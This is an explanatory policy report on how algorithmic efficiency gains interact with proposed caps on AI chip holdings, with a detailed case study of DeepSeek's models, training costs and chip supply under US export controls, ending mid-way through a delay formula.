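# Algorithmic efficiency gains and latecomers under limits on AI chip holdings

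## Chip caps, grandfathered stocks and algorithmic efficiency

Companies build and run the leading AI systems on specialised computer chips, and the number of chips a company or country controls strongly affects which systems it can build. Chips are also easier to count and trace than software or ideas, so AI governance researchers have looked to them as something states could limit by agreement, as they do enriched uranium. Such an agreement could set a holdings cap, which limits the number or total computing power of the AI chips that a state or company may hold. It could also grandfather existing stocks, letting holders keep the chips they had before the cap took effect, even if that leaves them above it. That would make the agreement easier to accept for those with the most chips, and it would favour early buyers.

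Developers keep finding better ways to train models, so the same chips yield more capable models each year. Some people expect latecomers, who hold few chips when the cap begins, to use these gains to catch up with incumbents, who hold many. A separate claim is that the gains make a chip cap useless for limiting what AI systems can do.

No treaty caps holdings of AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the nearest thing to one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft limits training runs and clusters of chips instead of total holdings, and they write that the political will to adopt it is lacking. Evidence about caps on holdings is therefore indirect, and comes from models of how computing power turns into capability, measurements of efficiency, and US restrictions on chip sales to China. The Chinese company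 DeepSeek came near the frontier in 2025 despite those restrictions.

### Chips and compute

AI chips are data-centre processors that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally developed for drawing images, but Google also designs its own chips, called tensor processing units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, adds up different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, based on their maximum rated FLOP/s. The conversion is rough because chips with the same rating can differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data.

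Developers use chips both to train models and to run them. In training, they pass enormous amounts of data through a model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes, and inference compute is the computing power used to run the finished model. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. Serving millions of users, however, takes thousands of chips.

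Training compute is computing speed multiplied by training time. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. A developer with a tenth of the chips would need nearly four months.

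Models have fairly regularly become more capable as training compute has increased. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the "scaling laws" behind this. As developers add compute, data and parameters, a model's error on its training task (for a language model, predicting the next word) falls smoothly, roughly as a power law. Particular skills are harder to predict from these laws and can appear abruptly. Developers have nonetheless invested heavily in scaling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year.

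Chips are useful for more than large training runs. Reasoning systems, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, do better with more inference compute. Researchers also need chips to try out ideas. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development.

### What a holdings cap limits

A training-compute threshold applies to individual training runs. If a run exceeds a set amount of FLOP, the developer must report it, get a licence for it, or not do it at all, depending on the rule. The EU's AI Act, for example, places additional requirements on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*. Such a rule doesn't limit how many chips a developer owns or how many models it trains below the threshold. A holdings cap limits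 the number of chips instead, so a developer can attempt a run of any size, but the run takes longer than it would with more chips.

A cluster-size limit covers chips that work together as one system, so a state could comply with it and still own a great many small clusters. Export controls bind the seller and do not require the buyer's consent. The US rules of October 2022, for example, prohibited selling the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. Such rules slow the growth of a buyer's stock, but they do not cap it or affect the chips the buyer already has.

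A cap on chip holdings would also need to define "hold". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI computing power to five American companies, most of which rent part of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all of their compute. A cap that counted only owned chips would have little direct effect on them, and a latecomer at its limit could rent more compute abroad.

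### Two forms of grandfathering

A treaty could freeze stocks by barring each party from ever holding more chips than it has on a given date, as declared by that party. Alternatively, it could set a common ceiling and let parties already above it keep their existing chips but add none. Both rules reward early buyers, but under a common ceiling latecomers can still add chips until they reach it.

Epoch AI estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Based on these estimates, the example gives an incumbent 100 units and a latecomer 20, where one unit is 50,000 H100s. The stock ratio, which is the incumbent's computing power divided by the latecomer's, is 5. The table also includes a newcomer with no chips.

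| Rule | Incumbent (100) may buy | Latecomer (20) may buy | Newcomer (0) may buy | Stock ratio, incumbent to latecomer, after buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at declared stocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Common ceiling of 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Common ceiling of 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Common ceiling of 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 1 |

A freeze makes the ratio permanent and shuts the newcomer out. The effect of a common ceiling depends on its level and on whether worn-out chips can be replaced. At 10 units, the latecomer keeps its existing chips only through grandfathering and can buy no more. At 100, the incumbent's privilege disappears as soon as the latecomer can afford to fill its allowance. Under the ceiling of 40, an incumbent that may not replace worn-out chips would drift down from 100 towards 40, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 towards 1.

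These rules also count computing power. If the treaty instead counted chips, and new chips were twice as fast as old ones, the latecomer could buy 20 chips under the ceiling of 40 and reach 60 units of computing power, against the incumbent's 100.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Critics have long objected that this unfairly divides states into those that may possess a dangerous capability and those that may not. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement on advanced chips and acknowledges that the agreement could face the same objection.

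### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises when developers find better model designs, improve training methods or prepare better data.

In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the records and found that training took 45 minutes in May 2024. By March 2026, after 77 successive records, it took 1.43 minutes on the same number and type of chips.

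The saving in FLOP is smaller than this saving in time, because some entrants only got the chips to run closer to their rated speed. In two analyses that METR cites, which start from OpenAI's original training of a model of this kind in 2019, the gain per FLOP is about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. The time saved helps a developer under a holdings cap either way, because the cap limits the rated speed of its chips but not how much of that speed it uses. However, the contest uses a very small model, and METR cautions that techniques that work at this scale may not work for the largest models.

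Savings in money differ from savings in computing power. According to figures reproduced in Willison (2026), training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cost about $43,000 at the time, while training a model that outscores it now costs about $73. Part of that drop comes from much cheaper computing, but a lower price per chip does not raise anyone's allowance under a cap on computing power.

Researchers express efficiency gains as effective compute:

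effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is the factor by which training has become more efficient since some reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what a developer would have needed to get the same model with the old methods. A second Epoch AI publication, on software progress, describes the gain as a shift of the curve that relates compute to capability, but warns that this picture is too simple because it assumes the same gain at every scale, whereas some innovations help more the more compute a developer has. Such scale-dependent gains would favour developers with large chip stocks.

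The shift has two consequences, which Heim and Pilz call the access effect and the performance effect in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given capability takes less compute to reach over time. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the compute needed to match a capability that has already been reached falls each year. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute reaches higher capability over time. Heim and Pilz count cheaper hardware towards both effects, but better algorithms alone also produce them.

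Effective compute has grown quickly because hardware has improved, spending on it has risen and algorithms have become more efficient, and these gains multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates the combined growth at about tenfold a year. A cap on total computing power would stop a holder at its limit from adding more through better hardware or higher spending, but it would not stop algorithms from improving.

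### Two arguments

Argument A says that efficiency gains wear away the incumbents' privilege:

1. Latecomers can obtain the efficiency gains.
2. The gains shrink the gap in capability between a large stock and a small one.
3. So the advantage that grandfathering gives to incumbents erodes.

Latecomers can obtain efficiency gains by reading published research, doing their own, or starting from open weights, the parameters of a trained model that its developer has published for anyone to run or adapt. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distillation can spread capabilities even from models whose weights are private, but it always needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself.

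Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because incumbents also benefit from the efficiency gains. Whether latecomers catch up depends largely on how the gap is measured. On a test with a maximum score, others eventually match the leader because the leader can't improve any further, but the length of task that a system can complete has no maximum, so the leader can stay ahead.

Argument B says that efficiency gains defeat the cap itself:

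1. The compute needed for any given capability keeps falling.
2. A holdings cap fixes chips and does not fix efficiency.
3. Nothing else about the chips limits capability.
4. So the cap does not constrain capability.

Barnett makes a similar argument about training thresholds and chip monitoring. He collects estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 per year, and argues that if a single consumer GPU ever sufficed to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governance through chips would probably become infeasible. He concludes instead that governments should act soon and also restrict some research. Scher and colleagues likewise hold that if only chips or only algorithms are limited, AI can still improve through the other.

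Premise 2 is that efficiency research can continue regardless of the cap, but that research also uses chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tests this premise by asking what share of past innovations developers could have made under limits of various sizes, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. They could still slow it somewhat. A cap could even speed up research into methods that need few chips, since an actor short of chips has more reason to look for them.

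Premise 3 is the least obvious. It requires that once an actor can train a model, the size of its chip stock no longer affects what the actor can do. But the actor must still run the model, and its chips limit how many copies it can run and how long each can work on a problem.

A concerns how far the latecomer is behind the incumbent. B concerns the absolute level of capability anyone can reach under the cap, and in particular whether they can cross a capability threshold, such as being able to give real help with a dangerous weapon. A latecomer deciding whether to sign would care most about A, while a government that wants the cap to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would care about B.

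A and B can each hold without the other. Suppose a freeze holds the incumbent's stock at 100 units and the latecomer's at 20, each can put its whole stock into one training run of fixed length, and both become three times as efficient every year. After two years the latecomer has an effective compute of 180, more than the incumbent had at the start, so it can now train a model that only the incumbent could train when the treaty began. But the incumbent has 900, so the ratio between them is still 5. B holds for that model, while A fails by this measure. Now suppose instead that, with the same stocks, the incumbent starts with methods three times as efficient as the latecomer's, and the only later progress is that the latecomer learns those methods. The ratio of effective compute falls from 15 to 5, so A holds. A capability that requires 1,000 units stays out of reach for both, so the cap still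 constrains them.

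## What DeepSeek achieved with restricted chips

DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, grew out of a hedge fund co-founded by its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that, in the company's own tests, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built from V3. DeepSeek trained both on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to make it legal to sell in China. People have since cited the two models as evidence that a latecomer can make up for a shortage of chips with better methods.

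DeepSeek also published accounts of how it trained these models, detailed enough to separate the savings that any developer could copy from the workarounds for the H800's particular weakness. The distinction matters because a holdings cap would restrict a latecomer differently from the US export rules.

### The H800

The US rules of October 2022 covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both limits. The H800 is an H100 with slower connections, which kept it just outside the rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the link between GPUs in the same server carries 400 gigabytes per second on the H800 and 900 on the H100. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for language models.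 The two chips have the same rating at the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI training needs.

In October 2023 the US government stopped using the speed of data transfer between chips as a test for its export ban and judged chips mainly by their computing power. This brought the H800, which Nvidia had been selling for less than a year, under the ban. Chinese buyers kept the H800s they already had, much as holders would if a limit on chip holdings grandfathered existing chips.

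A cap that counts rated FLOP/s would treat an H800 the same as an H100, so a latecomer under such a cap would not be handicapped by the H800's slow links. But DeepSeek was also short of chips, as a latecomer under a cap would be. Zhao and colleagues write that their network could in theory have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that they deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

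### How V3 saved compute and memory

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers (61 in V3). Each layer has an attention step, which adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward steps.

**Mixture of experts.** In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses every parameter, so a model twice as large needs about twice the compute per token. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward step into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Most of V3's layers have 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. A small gating network scores the 256 for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion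 for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta published in July 2024.

A few popular experts can receive most of the tokens, leaving the GPUs that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the gating network chooses. After every training step, it lowered the bonuses of overloaded experts a little and raised those of underused ones.

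**Multi-head latent attention** mostly saves memory when a model is running, which helps a developer who has to serve many users with few chips. To write its next token, a model needs numbers called keys and values for every earlier token. Developers keep these in the GPU's memory to avoid recomputing them, so they take up more space as the text gets longer. V3 learns during training how to compress them and stores the compressed version, which takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that comes to about 7 gigabytes for V3 and 52 for Llama, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory in total.

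DeepSeek trained with 8-bit numbers, while most developers use 16-bit ones. Using 8 bits halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed, but 8-bit numbers cover such a narrow range that a few unusually large values can spoil the precision of the rest. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 rounds off running totals too early when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test, so it moved the totals into 32-bit storage after every 128 additions. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

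A language model normally learns by predicting the next token. V3 also uses multi-token prediction, in which an additional module predicts the token after that, so each pass over the data gives the model more to learn from. The idea came from researchers at Meta. After training, DeepSeek can discard the module or use it to generate text faster. When it is used for generation, the module guesses one token ahead and the main model checks the guess, which is right 80% to 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report that this makes V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

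**Communication scheduling.** Mixture of experts creates a lot of traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so each token had to be sent to the GPUs holding its eight experts and the results sent back. This took about as long as the computation, so GPUs that computed and communicated in turn would have spent about half their time waiting.

DeepSeek worked around the links that Nvidia had slowed down in several ways. It limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network between servers only once per server, and faster links inside the server then pass it to the right GPUs. A schedule called DualPipe has each GPU work on one piece of data while it exchanges the results of another. DeepSeek also wrote low-level code that reserves 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks for handling traffic. It avoided tensor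 parallelism, a common way of splitting a single calculation across several GPUs, because that method depends heavily on the slowed links.

| Technique | What it mainly saves | Does it answer the H800's slow links? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Compute in training and use | No, it adds traffic |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory in use | No |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory in training | Partly, because smaller numbers also mean less traffic |
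| Multi-token prediction | Data in training, time in use | No |
| Four-server routing and DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Yes |

The largest savings would help anyone, including incumbents with unrestricted H100s. Most of the ideas were older than V3. Google researchers had trained large mixture-of-experts models years earlier, and Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, although no developer of a large open model had yet used it. DeepSeek's contribution was to make these ideas work together at scale, and it published the methods and much of the code.

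DeepSeek's techniques for coping with slow links were less permanent. For V4, released in 2026, it removed the limit of four servers per token. Its engineers also told chip makers that faster links bring little further benefit once they reach a certain speed relative to the chip's computing speed. For models like DeepSeek's, then, good engineering could largely make up for the limits that the 2022 rules placed on link speed. A cap on total computing power would leave less room for such workarounds.

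### What the final run cost

DeepSeek's figures for V3 cover three phases:

| Phase | H800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text | 2,664,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training, which turns the model into a useful assistant | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

The pre-training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took less than two months on 2,048 GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total training cost comes to $5.576 million.

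The company says that this figure covers only the official run and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It would also leave out failed or abandoned runs from that work and the cost of buying the chips. At $20,000 each, which is probably a low guess, 2,048 H800s would cost about $41 million.

The research itself used a non-negligible amount of compute. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. The larger was about the size of DeepSeek's previous model, V2, which took 155 billion FLOP per token. A single run of that kind would use about 4% of the compute of V3's final run, and this was only one test of one technique. Argument B depends on efficiency research continuing under a cap. DeepSeek continued its research with few chips, but needed considerably more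 compute than the headline figure includes.

Meta used 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times V3's total, for a model that scored no better. Most of the gap comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Llama. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. These figures imply that DeepSeek got only slightly more arithmetic out of each GPU-hour, about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP compared with Meta's 1.2 × 10¹⁸.

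The comparison with Llama also favors DeepSeek. Meta chose a dense design because it was simpler to train reliably, so the factor of 11 doesn't measure DeepSeek's lead over the best methods of the time, which were mostly secret.

The training time DeepSeek reports for V3 is consistent with its other figures, though some people doubted its numbers. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, and at 250 billion FLOP per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 2,048 H800s could do that in the reported time at about 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large run. Outsiders can't check the number of tokens.

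### R1

R1's training was cheaper still, because it started from the finished V3 base model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, describes how DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero. R1-Zero attempted problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects where a computer can check the final answer, and the training rewarded correct answers without prescribing how to reach them. During training, the model wrote increasingly long chains of reasoning and began to check its own work. Its score on AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

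R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and alternated further rounds of reinforcement learning with training on selected answers.

The paper's supplement reports a total of 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating training examples took the remaining 5,000. The total excludes the cost of V3 and is about 5% of that cost. Together, the two cost about $5.9 million. Many headlines in January 2025 reported V3's cost as R1's.

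Here too, the published cost covers only the final runs. DeepSeek acknowledged using A100s, an older Nvidia chip that the 2022 rules had barred from sale to China, for preparatory experiments with smaller models. So it owned AI chips beyond the H800 cluster it had described.

### The dispute of January 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Many commentators concluded that a small Chinese company had matched the best American models for under $6 million, that the export controls had failed, and that advanced chips mattered much less than investors had thought.

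*Rethinking LLM Advancement* makes a more careful version of this case. It argues that V3 shows that export controls cannot completely prevent a targeted country from developing models near the frontier, and that better algorithms could keep raising capabilities even if computing power stopped growing. This is close to argument B but claims less, because controls that don't completely stop a developer can still hold it back.

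Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that month in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier, and he judged V3 to be somewhat worse, by an amount equivalent to about a factor of two in compute. On those assumptions, a model like V3 should cost about one-eighth as much as the American models of a year before, and DeepSeek's stated cost was no lower than that. He concluded that V3 was close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older and cost a good deal less, but that the difference was far smaller than headlines had suggested.

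He also distinguished the cost of one training run from the company's total resources. He cited reports, which he said he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. These would have cost about $1 billion, and he estimated that they put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the major American developers. He expected developers to spend any savings on more capable models, which is the performance effect. He also expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, so he thought the controls mattered more after V3 than before.

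Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, and he had long supported the controls. He gave no exact cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the factor of two was his own judgement. His figures are in money, so they also reflect cheaper hardware. But the general point doesn't depend on his numbers, because V3's biggest saving came from a known technique and other developers were also making models cheaper to train.

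Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, argued in *The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) that the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips sold legally before October 2023, and for its purposes the H800 was about as good as an H100. A buyer cut off from new chips keeps its old data centres and is affected only when it needs to expand or replace them, while American companies build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. He added that learning to use fewer chips may itself require many chips for experiments, such as DeepSeek's trials of 8-bit training.

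SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules, with about 15% of the H100's rated speed. The 50,000 "Hopper" chips (the H800s, H100s and H20s) are therefore equivalent to only about 24,500 H100s, which is still 12 times the cluster that trained V3. DeepSeek has never confirmed the estimate, and its least certain part is the number of H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China.

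In a 2024 interview cited in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Liang said that bans on advanced chips, not a lack of money, were holding DeepSeek back. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

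If Chinese developers were behind in methods in mid-2024, as Liang estimated, part of DeepSeek's rapid progress with V3 came from closing a gap that had nothing to do with chips. A latecomer can gain that way only until its methods are as good as the incumbent's. V3 gives Argument A some support, since DeepSeek narrowed the gap with a small cluster. But V3 doesn't show how far efficiency alone would carry a latecomer that already uses the best methods.

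Critics of the chip controls were right that restricted chips had not kept DeepSeek from getting near the frontier within about a year, but Amodei and Heim correctly noted that one cheap training run is weak evidence of a company's total computing needs. Neither side had evidence about what would happen once the 2023 chips became old, so DeepSeek's later models are a better test.

### V3.2 and the V4 models

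DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. In the company's own tests, it performed about as well on reasoning tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training, compared with about 0.2% for the original V3. The company acknowledged that V3.2 still knew less about the world than the leading American models and attributed this to using less training compute. It planned to close the gap by scaling up pre-training.

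DeepSeek did scale up with V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token, so V4-Pro's pre-training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times as much as V3's. A smaller version, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token.

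Tripling training compute in 16 months is slow by frontier standards. If DeepSeek had matched the fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs, V4-Pro would have used more than eight times as much compute as V3. The threefold estimate leaves out post-training, which DeepSeek expanded between the two models, so the true growth may be somewhat higher.

Much of the new engineering in V4 reduces the compute and memory needed to process long texts. Most of its layers alternate between two kinds of attention. One merges the stored keys and values for every four tokens into a single entry, then uses only the most relevant entries. The other merges those for every 128 tokens. On a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute as V3.2 to produce each new token and 10% as much memory for stored keys and values, even though it is a much larger model. Such savings let a developer with few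 chips serve more users or let each copy of the model work for longer.

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by about 3 to 6 months. It bases this on reasoning tests, in which V4-Pro fell slightly short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores are uneven:

| Test | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 3,206 | 3,168 | 3,052 |
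| SimpleQA-Verified (factual questions, %) | 57.9 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, %) | 37.7 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| Apex (competition mathematics, %) | 38.3 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks, %) | 67.9 | 75.1 | 68.5 |

V4-Pro leads in programming contests but clearly trails in the hardest mathematics. V4-Flash, which has far fewer parameters, scored only 34.1% on the factual questions. DeepSeek attributes the gap to larger models retaining more knowledge, which fits its diagnosis of V3.2. Careful design can reduce the compute needed per token, but broad knowledge still seems to require a large model and a lot of pre-training.

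On 30 coding tasks taken from DeepSeek's own work, V4-Pro solved 67%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old, solved 70%. All these comparisons come from DeepSeek, which chose most of the tests and settings. Still, its 2026 estimate of being 3 to 6 months behind is shorter than the 7 to 10 months Amodei gave for V3, and DeepSeek had used only about three times as much pre-training compute as for V3. The two estimates can't establish a trend, because they measure different things and come from interested parties on opposite sides. Critics of the controls would also need to rule out gains from distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models), which US officials and rival companies accuse DeepSeek of using. DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally train on data generated by OpenAI's models.

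It is harder to establish which chips trained V4. DeepSeek tested its new method for overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading Chinese alternative, and found that it made general inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports that Huawei said its chips were used for some of V4's training. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether the export ban covered them.

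"Some of the training" can mean very different amounts, because pre-training needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks without errors, while post-training takes much less. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei said it had post-trained V4's full 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team did this after V4's release, so it isn't evidence of how DeepSeek originally trained the model. Feng (2026) noted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chip makers had succeeded at running models but were still struggling with training them, which is much more complex.

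DeepSeek's dependence on Huawei has grown since then. At the end of September 2026, it released versions of its main software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Shan and Patel (2026), describes an exchange in which Huawei supplies hardware and DeepSeek supplies the models and engineering that make it useful, because DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or possibly 2027.

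In November 2026, the Chinese newspaper *STAR Market Daily* reported, citing industry sources, that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the Ascend 950 as the planned core of the training hardware. If DeepSeek follows this plan, V5 will be its first flagship model pre-trained mainly on Chinese chips.

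## Whether efficiency gains shared by all close the gap

Once a latecomer has caught up on methods, as DeepSeek partly did with V3, each new method helps the incumbent just as much. Argument A then depends on its second premise, that efficiency gains narrow the capability gap between developers with large and small chip stocks. The cleanest way to test this premise is to assume that everyone gets the same gains at the same time. This assumption probably favors latecomers, because real developers keep some of their methods secret.

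### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from a simple equation:

p = f(b)

Here b is training compute, p is a model's performance on a direct measure such as accuracy, and f is the algorithmic efficiency that converts compute into performance. On a graph of performance against compute, improvements in f move the curve left (the access effect) and up (the performance effect). The full model starts with money and adds a second function for how many FLOP a dollar buys, but once a holder reaches a cap on computing power, only improvements in f can raise its performance.

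Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, and with a hypothetical "Capability X" that appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can train a model with Capability X. As methods improve, the large investor can train one first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor's models perform far above that level and have probably gained other capabilities that nobody else's models have.

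In the model, each actor's spending stays constant, all actors have equal access to efficiency gains, and each uses only the AI models it trains itself. Constant spending is an unrealistic assumption today, because large developers' spending has grown very fast, but it would be much closer to the truth under a freeze on chip stocks.

Because performance rises with compute, the large investor always stays ahead or level, and the size of its lead depends on the shape of f. Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to shrink where performance has a ceiling. The ceiling can be technical, when a model has learned everything its data can teach it about a task, or practical, when further improvement has no use. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a device that obeys a fixed list of spoken commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words. Others reach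 the same ceiling later, but where there is none, the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely.

### The delay in years

Google has an estimated 5 million H100 equivalents, about 20 times as many as a company with 250,000. If a treaty froze both stocks and each company put all its chips into training runs of the same length, shared efficiency gains that multiplied everyone's effective compute by g each year would still leave Google's runs with about 20 times the effective compute.

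The gap can also be expressed in time. The latecomer reaches the incumbent's starting level after t years, when g^t = 20, so

delay = ln 20 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the delay is 2.7 years. If they become ten times as efficient, it is 1.3 years. Published estimates of g vary widely, so the table gives both rates for several stock ratios.

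| Stock ratio | Delay at g = 3 (years) | Delay at g = 10 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

Faster progress shortens the delay but never removes it. The latecomer repeats each of the incumbent's achievements a fixed time later. A treaty that let the latecomer buy more chips would help less than one might expect, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio. At g = 3, each halving of the ratio saves the latecomer about seven and a half months. Training for longer is also impractical, since making up a factor of 20 would turn a three-month run into a five-year one.

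Without a treaty, the incumbent could keep buying. Suppose it multiplies its stock by k each year, as it has done in the past, while the latecomer's stock stays the same. The delay is now the time since the incumbent was at the latecomer's present level:

delay after t years = (ln 20 + t ln k) / ln(kg)

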